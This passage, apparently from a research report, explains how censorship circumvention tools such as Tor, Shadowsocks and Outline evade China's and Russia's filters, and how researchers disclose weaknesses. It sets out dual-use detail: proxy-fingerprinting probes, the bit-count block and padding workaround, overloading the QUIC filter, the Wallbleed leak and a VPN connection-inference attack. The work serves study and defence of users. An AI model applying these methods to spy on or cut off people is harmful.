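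In *Research paper "The Parrot is Dead"*, a 2013 message to a Tor mailing list, the tool developer George Kadianakis wrote that the paper had made him more doubtful about imitating other software. He had started to consider transports that run the real software instead, with a browser at one end and a web server at the other. Imitation also depends on the imitated software staying popular, and Microsoft retired Skype, one of the programs imitated, in May 2025.

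WebTunnel, which makes Tor traffic blend into ordinary encrypted web traffic, is the closest of Tor's current transports to this approach. CyberInsider's *Tor highlights evolving censorship evasion tactics during its most challenging year* reports that Russia had identified and blocked most WebTunnel bridges by the middle of 2025, within a year of the transport's introduction. Tor responded by giving out new addresses through Telegram. According to the Tor Project's *Staying ahead of censors in 2025* (2025), developers also let WebTunnel present a different site's name at the start of a connection to get past filters that admit only approved names. WebTunnel's use in Russia had grown again by January 2026.

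#### Hiding among traffic too costly to block

Even a censor who knows exactly how meek works must still decide whether to block a large cloud provider. Dixon and colleagues note that meek can be given away by its traffic, because the client must keep checking the server for new data and so sends far more requests than a normal browser. A machine-learning test caught 98% of meek connections with at most 0.02% false alarms, but it worked well only on the network it was trained on.

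The damage to meek came from its reliance on other companies. Dixon and colleagues had warned that it used an undocumented feature of the cloud providers' servers, which Google and Amazon then removed. Keeping the code secret would have done little to help, since the companies could see the traffic on their own servers.

Tor has since relied more on Snowflake. meskio and shelikhoo (2025) report in *Posts by meskio* that the developers strengthened it during Iran's wartime blackouts in 2025. They also deployed Conjure, which relies on unused addresses at cooperating internet providers. Snowflake's difficulties in Iran continued, and in April 2026 the Tor Project (2026) listed overload of the proxy pool and possible blocking there among its research tasks.

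#### When the censor allows only approved sites

All of these transports depend on the censor letting most traffic through. In 2006 Dingledine and Mathewson assumed that economic and political pressure would stop governments from blocking everything except a short list of sites. Russia now imposes such blocks at times, and according to the January 2026 support report, neither Tor nor any of its transports works during them.

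The government is also trying to make such blocking less disruptive. In August 2026 the digital ministry told hosting companies to move approved sites to separate ranges of addresses, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026) ("Internet operators told to create a separate network of 'whitelist' sites for Russians"). Once approved sites no longer share addresses with others, blocking all other addresses causes much less of the collateral damage that meek and its successors depend on.

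Russia has also budgeted nearly 60 billion rubles over three years for more conventional filtering, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet censorship* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Власти задумали массово блокировать VPN у россиян с помощью искусственного интеллекта* ("The authorities plan to block Russians' VPNs en masse with artificial intelligence") (2026) reports that the ministry has proposed using AI to make VPN blocking 95% effective. If that works at all, it will further reduce the value of secrecy, because engineers can train a classifier on a tool's traffic without reading anything about its design.

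### Where obscurity and frequent change help

Dingledine and Mathewson recognized that openness had drawbacks. They assumed that a censor's attention grows with a tool's popularity and publicity, and they thought Tor had escaped blocking until 2006 mainly because it had too few users to matter. They asked whether it would be better to spread their own system by word of mouth and build up a network of bridges before the censors took an interest.

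A privately modified tool has a similar advantage. Censors usually write detection rules for the popular version, so a small change may be enough to escape them. Even an accidental change can work. In mid-2019, the Tor Project noticed that connections between certain newer versions of its software no longer set off China's active probing. Its best guess was that a routine update had changed the list of ciphers the program offered. The code was all public, but the GFW's rule was out of date.

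A tool that relies on obscurity endangers its users once a censor learns to recognize it. If the tool has only fifty users, the censor can identify fifty people who went to unusual trouble to avoid it, whereas each user is harder to single out among a million. The Global Internet Freedom Consortium called the quiet approach the "Mouse's way" and the mass-market approach the "Tiger's way". It preferred the mass-market approach, although a widely used tool is a bigger target.

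Much of the protection Ultrasurf seemed to get from secrecy may have come from frequent changes. Anderson observed that UltraReach answered each round of blocking with a new version containing new entry addresses, and he was impressed by how well this worked. In April 2012, a tester in China found that the versions under test tried blocked addresses and failed, while newer versions contained new addresses. An open project can also respond to blocking with updates. When Iran blocked Tor in September 2011 because its security certificates expired unusually soon, Tor released a fix the same day, and only the relays and bridges had to install it.

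Changes that users have to install take longer. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) describes increasing removals of VPN apps from app stores, which cut off updates along with new downloads. To avoid this problem, *Just add WATER* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving each tool a small, permanent component that can run modules written in WebAssembly, a format that works on nearly any device. The tool passes its data to a module, which disguises it using one method and sends it across the network. Developers can change the disguise by sending users a new module over any channel that still works, without updating the app. Several tools can use the same module, even if they are written in different programming languages.

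As a test, Chi and colleagues turned the real Shadowsocks program into a module by adding 142 lines of code. They then applied the patch that Shadowsocks had adopted against China's blocking of fully encrypted traffic, and it worked without changes. The module was slow, at about 46 megabits per second against 2,310 for the original, but few people behind a national firewall have a connection fast enough for the difference to matter. In future work they wanted to give each module its own variant of a protocol, so that a blocking rule written for one would not match the others and changing variants would be almost as easy as changing a key.

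Downloadable code adds a new risk because a malicious module could connect to any destination its author chose and leak the user's data. Chi and colleagues want developers to sign each module and tools to reject any without a trusted signature, which makes the signing key the most important secret to protect.

### Which secrets are cheap to replace

The table runs roughly from the secrets that a project can replace in a day to those it can't replace at all.

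| What the censor has learned | What it takes to recover |
|---|---|
| One bridge's address or password | A new one, and a safe way to tell that bridge's users |
| What a transport's traffic looks like | New code on servers and users' devices, or a new module in a system like WATER |
| The full list of bridges | New addresses for all of them at once |
| An unpublished flaw in the filter that a tool relies on | Another flaw, which developers may not find |
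| A key built into every copy of a program | An update for every user; without forward secrecy, recorded traffic stays readable |
| The key that signs updates or modules | A genuine new version for every user, while the censor can send out convincing fakes |
| Who used the tool and what they read | Nothing |

Even replacing addresses, the first row of the table, is easy only while new ones are available, as Tor found in China. Snowflake handles this best because its pool of addresses keeps renewing itself. The last row shows why some secrets are better not kept at all. UltraReach could change its entry addresses with every release, but it could not take back a log once someone else had a copy.

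## Reporting weaknesses and fixes to the developers of circumvention tools

Developers can replace an exposed secret only once they know it has been exposed. Researchers who find a weakness usually report it through coordinated disclosure, in which they privately tell the people who can fix it and publish after an agreed time. The practice comes from commercial software, where one company usually controls a product and can send every customer an update. A circumvention protocol, by contrast, may have many independent versions, some written by people who can't safely use their real names.

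The steps are simple to list:

1. Confirm the weakness, and repeat the tests until a bad connection or a wrong guess can't explain the result.
2. List every affected project, including other versions of the same protocol.
3. Contact the maintainers privately, with a test they can run themselves and, if possible, a fix.
4. Agree on a publication date that gives the slower projects time.
5. Check that the fix works and has reached users.
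6. Publish.

How long to wait before publishing depends on whether the censor is already exploiting the weakness. If it isn't, waiting does users little harm, while a leak could cut off their access. If the censor is already using the weakness to block people, every week of delay keeps them offline.

### Recognizing servers that never reply

Obfs4 and similar protocols resist active probing by not replying to clients they can't authenticate. Frolov, Wampler and Wustrow (2020) showed in *Detecting Probe-resistant Proxies* that this silence is unusual enough to identify a proxy. They sent requests in several common protocols to about 433,000 servers they had seen in ordinary use on a University of Colorado network, and 94% answered with some data. A censor could rule out all the servers that answered.

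The remaining servers differed in how they ended a connection. A forum summary headed *Detecting Probe-resistant Proxies* explains this with a server that reads exactly 50 bytes before it checks the client's secret:

- If a stranger sends 49 bytes, the server waits for the missing byte and closes the connection normally after 30 seconds.
- If the stranger sends 50 bytes, the check fails and the server closes the connection normally at once.
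- If the stranger sends 51 bytes, the server closes the connection at once with a reset, because Linux sends a reset when a program leaves data unread.

Shadowsocks servers changed their behavior at 50 bytes, Psiphon's at 24 and Lantern's at 256, and few ordinary servers changed at those points. Frolov and colleagues combined several such tests and could identify most kinds of proxy while wrongly flagging fewer than one ordinary server in 100,000. Eight servers in their sample matched Psiphon's pattern, and Psiphon's developers confirmed that seven were theirs. The tests could not reliably identify Telegram's proxy, because it never closed a failed connection and thousands of ordinary servers behave the same way.

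The researchers told the developers about the weaknesses, and the developers released fixes over the following months. The paper came out at a conference that opened on February 23, 2020.

| Tool | Fix | Days before the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Psiphon | May 13, 2019 | 286 |
| obfs4 | June 21, 2019 | 247 |
| Outline | September 4, 2019 | 172 |
| Lantern | October 31, 2019 | 115 |

This was a sensible order of events for an attack that no censor was known to be using in full. But an open-source fix can reveal the weakness. Anyone who read the obfs4 change in June and wondered why it was made could have tried the same test on Lantern's servers, which kept the flaw for another 132 days. The developers could have prevented this by releasing all the fixes on the same day, but then obfs4 users would have stayed exposed until Lantern was ready.

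Some of the fixes also left a timeout that a censor could look for. Psiphon's servers now keep reading from a failed connection forever, but the other three close it after a quiet period, whose length can be distinctive. In the Colorado data, 82% of servers closed connections at one of ten common intervals. A proxy that chose 74 seconds at random would have shared that behavior with only 0.02% of servers. Frolov and colleagues recommended never closing the connection, but accepted that some developers would not want to keep so many useless connections open.

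### The probes China was already sending

Chinese users had been reporting blocked Shadowsocks servers since May 2019, the month of Psiphon's fix. *How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks*, published by Alice, Bob and colleagues in October 2020, explained how the GFW found these servers. It picked out suspicious connections by the length and randomness of the first data packet, then probed the server. The researchers ran their own servers in Britain and the United States, connected to them from China, and collected 51,837 probes from 12,300 addresses.

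Some of the probes were copies of a real client's first packet, either exact or with a few bytes changed. Others were random data in groups of neighboring lengths, such as 7, 8 and 9 bytes or 48, 49 and 50. Those lengths would help a censor find the exact length at which a server's behavior changes. Frolov and colleagues were reporting that weakness to developers at about the same time. The main experiment began in September 2019, after three of the four fixes were out, so its dates can't show whether the GFW's engineers found the idea themselves or noticed the fixes.

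Alice and colleagues then tested eight releases of two Shadowsocks programs. Older releases reacted to probes in recognizable ways, while newer ones simply waited. One of the recognizable reactions was left over from an earlier attempt to repair the protocol, which shows why developers need to test fixes as carefully as researchers test weaknesses. A Shadowsocks request includes a byte for the type of address the client wants, and only three of its 256 values are valid. Under one of the older encryption methods, a random probe should therefore have passed this check 3 times in 256. The repair had left one program ignoring half of the byte, which raised the chance to 3 in 16. A censor would then have needed about 5 random probes on average, instead of 85, to see the server react differently.

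A different defense works against copied packets. A server can reject them if it remembers the random value that begins each genuine connection, but it may forget those values when it restarts. The GFW sent copies after delays ranging from 0.28 seconds to 570 hours, or nearly 24 days. GFW Report therefore advised developers to make servers remember the values after a restart, or to have users change their passwords after each restart.

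Anonymous, Anonymous and colleagues (2019) posted preliminary results on December 29, 2019, ten months before the conference paper of the same title, and some developers changed their software in response. Because China was already sending the probes, its censors mainly learned from the posting how much outsiders had noticed. The final paper carried more risk because Alice and colleagues had built a simulator that sent random probes of every length from 1 to 99 bytes, partly to find reactions that the GFW might not yet be exploiting.

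According to Wu and colleagues, the strengthened versions of Shadowsocks, Outline and V2Ray (another widely used proxy program) went unblocked in China from September 2020 until November 2021. The GFW then began blocking them without needing probes.

### Working out the 2021 block

On November 6, 2021, users in China reported that their Shadowsocks and V2Ray servers had stopped working. Two days later, as a plenary session of the Communist Party's Central Committee opened in Beijing, an Outline developer saw usage from China drop. Anonymous and colleagues confirmed on November 14 that the GFW was blocking random-looking traffic in real time, and announced this publicly on November 16. They suspected that the censor had changed methods because defenses against probing had improved.

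They took longer to find the rule. In their early report, they concluded that the GFW blocked connections with less than 70% printable characters (ordinary letters, digits, punctuation and spaces). This didn't explain two of their results. Of the 256 possible one-byte messages, 40 triggered blocking. When they added a newline character to each, the number rose to 92, and they wrote that they did not understand why.

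Both numbers fit the bit-count rule that Wu and colleagues later identified, whose blocked range is 3.4 to 4.6 set bits per byte. Of the 256 possible bytes, 70 have exactly four set bits. The GFW exempts the 30 that are printable characters, leaving 40. A two-byte message is in the blocked range if it has 7, 8 or 9 set bits in total. A newline has two, so the other byte must have 5, 6 or 7. There are 56, 28 and 8 such bytes, or 92 in all.

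The GFW also exempted a first packet if it began like ordinary web traffic, began with six printable characters, contained more than 20 printable characters in a row, or was more than half printable characters.

When no exemption applied, the GFW blocked the connection with a probability of 26.3%. A single successful connection was therefore weak evidence that a message was exempt, so Wu and colleagues tried each message up to 25 times. A non-exempt message would get through all 25 times with a probability of 0.737^25, or about 1 in 2,000.

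The GFW limited the block to certain data centers, so 98% of the 5.5 million foreign addresses that Wu and colleagues scanned were unaffected. They estimated the collateral damage at 0.6% by applying the blocking rules to 1.7 billion connections. The GFW blocked 26.3% of the connections that matched its rules, so even if it had applied them to every network, it would have cut off roughly 0.16% of all connections at first contact.

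Part of this analysis could help a censor. Many of the wrongly matched connections started with the same few bytes, and the paper lists the ten most common starting sequences. A censor could remove about 9% of the errors by exempting connections that start with either of the top two.

### Getting a packet past the bit count

Suppose the first packet of a proxy connection has 100 bytes and 400 set bits. It averages 4.0 set bits per byte, inside the blocked range between 3.4 and 4.6. Adding bytes of value zero lowers the average because they lengthen the packet without adding set bits. With 17 of them the average is 400 ÷ 117, or 3.42, which is still in the blocked range. With 18 it is 400 ÷ 118, or 3.39, and the GFW lets the packet through.

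A row of zeros at the end would be easy to recognize, so Wu and colleagues' method also shuffles all the bits. Both ends of the connection derive the shuffle order from their shared password, which lets the receiver reverse the shuffle. The sender also includes the amount of padding as an encrypted four-byte number, so that the receiver can remove the right amount. This number looks random and contains about 16 ones, which raises the padding needed in this example from 18 bytes to 19. The sender can also add ones instead of zeros to raise the average above 4.6 ones per byte, with about the same overhead.

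The other workaround is simpler and needs no change to the server. Each Shadowsocks connection starts with 16 or 32 random bytes, and the user's program can choose printable characters for the first six. Wu and colleagues considered this a stopgap because a censor could skip the first few bytes and examine the rest.

### Who received the fixes, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 6, 2021 | Users report the block |
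| November 16, 2021 | The researchers announce it publicly |
| January 13, 2022 | They share the six-byte workaround with a group of developers |
| January 14, 2022 | Shadowsocks-rust, V2Ray and Sagernet have added it |
| October 4, 2022 | The developer of Shadowsocks-go adds a version |
| October 14, 2022 | The researchers release a modified Shadowsocks with the padding method |
| October 25, 2022 | Outline's developers adopt a customizable version of the six-byte workaround |
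| March 7, 2023 | The GFW is still blocking random traffic |
| March 15, 2023 | The block has ended |
| April 20, 2023 | Date of the appendix that reports the end |
| August 9, 2023 | The conference opens |

In a later summary written for a competition, Wu and colleagues say that Lantern, Psiphon, Conjure and ExpressVPN also used the findings. Competing gave them a reason to stress their influence, but the code changes are public and anyone can check several of them.

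It is harder to tell how many users benefited. The number of Outline servers that share statistics had doubled by January 2023, but that is not a count of people using the workaround. Some users in Iran had found that Outline's version did not work, but one service provider said that after turning the feature on, it went from being completely blocked in Iran to serving 850,000 people a day there.

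To confirm that the block had ended, the researchers tested 142,827 addresses that it had affected. From China, they sent each address random data and, as a control, the same amount of zeros, which had never triggered the block (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023, *USENIX'23 Artifact Appendix*). About 6,000 addresses still failed with random data but not with zeros, so few that ordinary network faults were the likely cause.

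The final paper can't have caused the end of the block, because it came out afterwards. The workarounds also kept working for over a year in public view. The private message of January 13 kept the six-byte method secret for a day at most, because the developer of Shadowsocks-rust titled the public code change "Security: First 6 bytes of payload should be printable characters". The early report on the block had also recommended fixing the first six bytes. China's censors could therefore have learned the method, but they apparently did nothing to counter it.

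But outsiders don't know why the GFW stopped blocking. The workarounds may have made the block useless, the collateral damage may have been too high, or the censors may have been testing a system for later use. The dates also can't show that telling developers privately was better than posting the workaround at once, since there was no similar case for comparison. Publishing the full paper wasn't much of a test in China either, because the block it described had already ended.

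### Where the procedure breaks down

Researchers may not know whom they are writing to. Several of the developers who adopted the workarounds go by names such as zonyitoo, nekohasekai and database64128, and a stranger can't easily check whether they also work for the censor. Wu and colleagues relied partly on an introduction, and thanked the Outline developer Vinicius Fortuna for helping them reach the community. The people reporting a weakness may be anonymous too. David Fifield presented the 2020 Shadowsocks study on behalf of Alice and colleagues, most of whom have never been publicly identified. Developers can't judge a report like that by its authors' reputation, so they need a test they can run themselves.

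A protocol with many versions has no single maintainer who can agree to a publication date for all of them. Neither Frolov and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues mention agreeing on a date, and theirs probably depended on the conference calendar. Fixes can also reach some versions late or not at all. Three projects adopted the six-byte workaround within a day, but Outline took more than nine months. Frolov and colleagues list a fix for Outline's version of Shadowsocks but none for the Python version they also tested. Their rough estimate, extrapolated from eight suspected servers, was that about 2,300 machines worldwide were running the Python version.

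Even a finished fix may not reach users, because everyone who runs a private Shadowsocks server has to install the update. Alice and colleagues tested some older releases that major Linux distributions or popular installation scripts still supplied, so a new user could follow the usual instructions and install a version with a known weakness. In the invented user-month example, the share of users who had updated mattered most, so it makes sense to prefer fixes that need a change at only one end of the connection. The six-byte workaround needed a new client, while the padding method needed changes at both ends.

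Researchers could look for old servers by scanning the internet for machines that still show the old behavior, but the scan would produce a list of proxy addresses that a censor could use. Counts from the developers are safer, although they cover only the users who agree to share statistics.

The risk of informing censors is hardest to avoid on public forums, which the GFW's suppliers can read as easily as papers. But the investigation of the 2021 block started with users' public complaints, and many people who run proxies can't be reached any other way. A reasonable compromise is to openly discuss existing blocks and workarounds, such as splitting a message to get past the QUIC filter, and to keep weaknesses that no censor is known to exploit off the forums until the main projects have fixed them.

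### A flaw that no company would own

All of this assumes that somebody can fix the weakness. Tolley, Morse and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural VPN Vulnerabilities, Disclosure Fatigue, and Structural Failures*, describe seven years of reporting one that nobody accepted as theirs. It comes from the way VPNs and operating systems work together, and it lets an attacker learn about a VPN user's connections without decrypting anything:

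1. The attacker controls a Wi-Fi network, or a point further along the line, and can both watch the user's traffic and add forged packets.
2. The attacker sends packets to the private addresses that the VPN might have given the user's device.
3. When a guess is right, the device reacts, and the attacker sees an encrypted packet with a telltale size or timing.
4. By repeating this, the attacker can find out whether the device is connected to a particular site, and can then cut the connection.

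The researchers first told companies about the attack in 2019. OpenVPN said that its software had no flaw and blamed the operating system. The maintainer of WireGuard, another VPN protocol, answered promptly and proposed settings that reduced the danger without removing it. NordVPN declined to engage after being contacted at least four times. Apple announced a fix in iOS 13.6, but the attack kept working until iOS 17.2.1. Google released several patches for Android, including one in January 2025 that responded to a report from December 2021.

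The usual system for tracking such problems, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog, made this harder to see. This public catalog gives each software flaw a number. MITRE, which runs it, told the researchers that it covers mistakes in particular programs, not behavior that many products share. The form of the attack that works from the VPN server's side of the connection therefore never got a number. The form that targets the user's device got several, and each looked settled once a company released a patch. Staff also changed over the years, so the researchers often had to explain the problem again.

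In late 2025 Tolley and colleagues repeated the attack on a new Android phone with the October security updates. It worked against all six tools they tried, including Lantern, Psiphon and Tor's Orbot. The researchers could detect active connections and break them, though they didn't decrypt any traffic. In a country that punishes people for using Tor, detection alone may be enough to do harm. The tools' developers can't fully fix the problem because it lies in the operating system.

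Tolley and colleagues propose a public registry for flaws of this kind. Each flaw would have one entry covering every affected product, and the entry would stay open as long as anyone could reproduce the attack, whatever the companies said. It would record the date of each new test and rate the flaw by how much it could harm users. Someone teaching journalists to use Orbot could then look up whether the problem remained.

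The registry would also give attackers an up-to-date list of unfixed weaknesses, possibly with test programs attached. For the VPN flaw, the list would add little danger because the method has been public since 2019. An entry for a weakness that no censor had discovered would be much riskier, and would have to stay private until a fix was available. The registry couldn't force Google or Apple to change anything, but an entry that stayed open for seven years would be harder to dismiss than a series of closed ones.

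## Deciding what to tell the censor about flaws in its own equipment

When a researcher reports a flaw in a browser, the company behind it normally wants to fix it, and the fix makes users safer. Only the censor's own engineers can fix a flaw in the Great Firewall, and a report might help them block more. Ali Zohaib, who helped study the QUIC filter, said in an article by Manning CICS, the University of Massachusetts Amherst's computing college, that ordinary disclosure "breaks down when the system itself is the harm". But if the researcher keeps quiet, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it against ordinary people.

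Researchers also have nobody to negotiate with. A software company can answer questions and agree on a publication date, but Chinese officials rarely admit that the filter exists. Vulnerability reports in China officially go to CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. Users can't install a fix themselves or choose a different filter.

### Wallbleed: two years of watching a leak

Wallbleed, a flaw in some of the GFW's DNS devices, made them leak up to 125 bytes of memory per forged answer. A DNS query splits a domain name into pieces, each preceded by a number that gives its length, and the devices didn't check these numbers properly. If a number was too large, the device read past the end of the query and copied whatever came next in its memory into the forged answer.

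Fan and colleagues began studying the flaw in October 2021. From November 21 they sent 100 malformed queries a second from an American university to a machine they rented in Beijing. Over two years they collected 5.1 billion answers. After looking through a sample by hand, they had a program search the rest for telltale phrases and report only the number of matches. It counted about 2 million web cookies, the short texts that often keep a user logged in, and nearly 27,000 web addresses containing a password field. It also found more than 40,000 email commands that name the sender.

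To confirm that the fragments came from live traffic, the researchers sent marked packets across the border for four weeks in 2023 and recovered pieces of them in 3,521 answers. Nearly all the pieces were less than 1.5 seconds old. In August 2023 they sent one query to every address on the older, IPv4 internet. Flawed devices answered for 242 million addresses, in every province of China. They also answered for a few thousand abroad, because some traffic between other countries passes through China.

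Fan and colleagues planned to learn as much as they could from the flaw and then report it to CNCERT. They said they would report it because others could use it to spy on users and because fixing it would not change how effective DNS censorship was.

The GFW's engineers repaired the devices before any disclosure, in two stages, in early September 2023 and from October 22 to November 1. The researchers could follow the repairs because they were testing about a million Chinese addresses every 15 minutes. They also sent ordinary queries for the same banned name to tell a repaired device from one that was switched off. On each of the last three days, a large block of addresses stopped leaking between 10 a.m. and noon.

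The repair was incomplete, and a slightly different query still made the devices leak. Sheffey, one of the researchers, said in the talk *A Tale of Two Leaks* that the team found this variant within hours. They used it until the engineers finished a second repair on the afternoon of March 28, 2024. The team had still not written to CNCERT, and there was no longer anything to report. Their measurements ended in April.

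### Was the silence justified?

The best argument for waiting is that Wallbleed leaked data only when someone sent the device a malformed query. As long as nobody else knew about the flaw, only the researchers were collecting strangers' traffic, and they were trying to protect it.

But they had reason to think that others might know. In 2010 the group gfwrev had published a one-line script that exploited a similar flaw, which the censor later fixed. Fan and colleagues credit that script as their inspiration. It also inspired Sakamoto and Wedwards, who found Wallbleed independently in September 2023 and describe their work in *Bleeding Wall* (2024). Using test sites in five countries, they collected 13 billion fragments in three days, more than twice as many as the first team had in two years. Their programs counted over 3 million pieces of possibly sensitive data, although most of the few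 that the researchers inspected were incomplete. They also recovered about one in every thousand of their own marked packets. An intelligence service could have done all this in 2021 without users being able to tell.

The researchers also learned less during the delay than its length suggests. Their first study of how the flaw worked ended on February 10, 2022, and the next began on May 9, 2023. For the 15 months in between, their timeline lists only the continuous collection. Caution explains part of the gap. For the first 18 months, the researchers sent queries only to machines they controlled, in case the queries crashed someone else's equipment. The collection did reveal one unexpected change in September 2022, when four unexplained bytes at the start of each fragment disappeared from half of the answers. The researchers suspected that this was connected to how the device divided its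 work, but they couldn't confirm it.

The more informative results came from experiments in 2023 and 2024, most of which took days or weeks. They showed that each device runs several separate processes, that the flaw affected the whole country, and that engineers update the equipment in large blocks. If the team had reported the flaw in 2022, it might even have been able to watch a repair sooner. None of these findings gave users a new way around the blocking, so users benefited only indirectly, if at all.

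By the researchers' own reasoning, repairing the flaw would not have strengthened censorship, so staying silent did not protect any circumvention tool. It let them keep looking inside the firewall while other people bore the risk. Encore had the same conflict of interest, since the people weighing the risks also wanted the study to happen. Delaying disclosure by some months for planned experiments seems defensible, but two years is hard to justify. The team could have set an end date at the start and extended it only for a particular experiment.

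The team's conduct after November 2023 is even harder to defend. The engineers had just shown that they wanted to close the leak, and the team could have told them in a short note what they had missed. Instead, the team scanned the whole IPv4 internet again on March 6, 2024. It had limited each leak to 14 bytes in the earlier scans, but acknowledges that it failed to set such a limit this time.

The censor evidently didn't want its equipment to leak, since it had fixed the 2010 flaw and went on to repair Wallbleed twice. CNCERT might still have ignored a report, but the researchers would have risked little more than their access to the flaw by emailing one.

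Long experiments can also reveal a flaw to the censor. The censor began the first stage of repairs within about three weeks of the August 2023 scan, around the time that Sakamoto and Wedwards started testing. Nobody outside the censor's organization knows what prompted the repair, but millions of strange queries may have alerted the censor.

Researchers can also be wrong that a flaw has been fixed. Sakamoto and Wedwards wrote that the GFW had fixed the flaw completely, so nobody could exploit it any more. They had watched their own queries stop working city by city, but the variant that the other team found kept working until March 2024. Before researchers publish a flaw they believe is fixed, they need to look for variants as well as repeat their original test.

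### The ethics board's exemption and the stored data

Fan and colleagues had told their university's IRB that the fragments might include other people's traffic and personal information "such as IP addresses", and asked whether the project needed a full review. The board exempted it as not involving human subjects. Reviewers of the paper thought this decision missed important ethical questions and asked the researchers to challenge it. The researchers refused. They agreed that the work raised difficult questions but thought these fell outside an IRB's job, and that authors shouldn't have to fight their own board.

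The reviewers had a stronger case here than they would have had with Encore, whose data described filters. Wallbleed's data was strangers' traffic, and a cookie or password can be identifiable private information, which the federal definition covers. The passage the researchers quote from their application mentions neither. They could have gone back to the board once their program began counting both, to give it a much clearer picture of what it was exempting. But they rightly said that an exemption isn't an ethical approval.

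The conference, NDSS, handled the paper much as SIGCOMM had handled Encore. According to CyberInsider's *Wallbleed Flaw in China's Great Firewall Exposed Private Data*, the conference's ethics review board examined the work, and the program committee accepted the paper without endorsing the methods. The committee was concerned about the risks of probing a government-run system and advised researchers to get legal guidance before similar studies.

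After discussions with the reviewers, the team deleted the collected data before publication. By then the oldest fragments were about three years old. Deletion ended the risk that someone would steal the data, but now nobody can recheck the counts against the original answers. The researchers did publish their code and anonymized data.

Collecting less data would have protected people better. A single leaked byte is enough to prove that the flaw exists. Fan and colleagues conceded that four bytes per answer might have been enough to discover the change of September 2022, but pointed out that they couldn't have known this beforehand. They could have collected long fragments briefly, worked out how much they needed, and then collected only that. They also considered analyzing each answer as it arrived and storing nothing, but decided against it because they would have missed changes they weren't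 looking for.

### One QUIC study, three routes of disclosure

Zohaib and colleagues faced the same problem with the GFW's QUIC filter, but they had several findings and reported them to different people.

#### The attack that could cut users off

The researchers targeted only their own machines when they tested how well an attacker could make the filter block innocent machines by forging sender addresses. They rented one server in each of the 32 regions outside China where Amazon offers them, and had each server send a DNS query to their machine in Guangzhou every five seconds for half an hour. Meanwhile, a single computer in the United States sent requests forged to look as if they came from those servers.

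During the attack, only 3% to 7% of queries arrived for 17 of the 32 servers. Seven more servers lost about a third to two thirds of their queries. The other eight lost none, probably because their traffic passed through different filtering devices from the forged requests. An attacker with several well-placed computers could presumably have done more.

On January 22, 2025, the team emailed CNCERT and Fang Binxing, the "father of the GFW". They wrote in English and Chinese and linked to a private web page in each language. They recommended permanently switching off the QUIC filter. "The fix we asked for was to stop censoring," Zohaib told Manning CICS. They also asked for networks to block outgoing packets with forged sender addresses.

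Nobody replied. The English page had 37 visits between January 24 and February 24, and the Chinese page had none. An automatic scanner that opens every link in an email would probably have visited both, so it seems likely that a person read the message, but the visits don't show who.

On March 13 the filter stopped reacting to QUIC traffic from outside China. This prevented attackers abroad from using it this way, but not attackers inside the country. The report may have prompted the change. Zohaib and colleagues point to a similar change after researchers publicly described the GFW's blocking of ESNI. But the filter had already stopped reacting to incoming traffic at most of their test locations on September 30, 2024, almost four months before the email. The engineers may have been finishing something they had already started, and the March date also fits the political calendar, so the case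 is weak evidence that reporting to CNCERT works.

The team then published the attack while it still worked from inside China. Publication normally puts pressure on a company that has ignored a report, but it puts much less on the Chinese government. The researchers argued that the censor was unlikely to remove the filter and that people should know about the danger. Publication could also reach network operators, who can block forged packets without changing the filter. However, it gave attackers in China a tested method, although the general idea was already public. Bock, Alaraj and colleagues (2021) mention a separate study in which members of their team had turned censors' blocking against innocent machines. China introduced the QUIC filter three years later with the same kind of weakness.

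#### The method of overloading the filter

Zohaib and colleagues report in a poster that when they flooded the filter with packets to decrypt, about 80% of their forbidden connections got through. Because the overload affected only the censor's equipment, the researchers told circumvention developers about the flaw privately and then published it in the paper. They didn't warn the censor, because its engineers could have strengthened the filter before anyone else had learned from the flaw.

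The researchers also had to decide whether to run the test, which sent up to 1.5 million packets a second and might have disturbed other people's connections. They set the packets to expire after passing the filter but before reaching the destination network. They limited the traffic to less than 4 gigabits per second, a small share of what an international link can carry, and kept checking that ordinary traffic was getting through. They had also noticed that the filter already missed many connections at busy times of day without harming other traffic, so they expected that overloading it would not harm other traffic either.

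The censor probably knew about this weakness, because it would have seen on its own equipment that blocking dropped during the day. Publishing may have made the repair more urgent, as the researchers acknowledged. It's less clear how much users gained, since few people can send that much traffic and simpler ways around the filter already existed. Protocol designers may benefit for longer, since the finding suggests that even weak encryption forces censors to use more resources.

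#### The ways around the filter

The researchers sent their evasion methods to the developers of Firefox, of the QUIC libraries Neqo and quic-go, and of circumvention tools including Lantern, Hysteria, sing-box, V2Ray and Xray. The main method split the site's name between pieces of the opening message.

| Software | Release with splitting | Date in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neqo, Firefox's QUIC library | 0.12.0 | January 27 |
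| Firefox | 137 | April 30 |
| sing-box | 1.12.0 (beta 17) | May 22 |
| quic-go | 0.52.0 | May 23 |
| V2Ray | 5.33.0 | May 26 |
| Xray | 25.6.8 | June 6 |
| Hysteria | 2.6.2 | June 7 |

The researchers didn't prompt every change in the table. Neqo's developers had added splitting before the researchers contacted them, to keep network equipment from relying on one fixed form of the message. Chrome also began sending opening messages too large for one packet in September 2024 and got past the filter by accident. The censor's engineers could therefore see the weakness in everyday browser traffic, and keeping it secret would have protected very little. The circumvention tools benefited more clearly. Four of them updated within about two weeks of the quic-go release because they all use that library. In this case, contacting one library's developers largely replaced contacting each tool's developers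 separately.

### Two questions that decide whom to tell

Both teams decided by asking whether the flaw hurt users and whether repairing it would improve censorship. Fan and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't have been obliged to report an error that only let some forbidden connections through. Zohaib's team applied the same reasoning when it told CNCERT about the forged-address attack but not the overload.

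| | A repair would not improve censorship | A repair would improve censorship |
|---|---|---|
| **The flaw hurts users** | Tell the censor. Examples: Wallbleed, the forged-address attack | Hard case |
| **The flaw hurts only the censor** | No duty to tell the censor | Tell circumvention developers first. Examples: overloading the QUIC filter, splitting the site's name |

The rule determines whom researchers tell first about a flaw, but the censor can still read the paper later. It sets no deadline for reporting, so a team could follow it and still wait two years.

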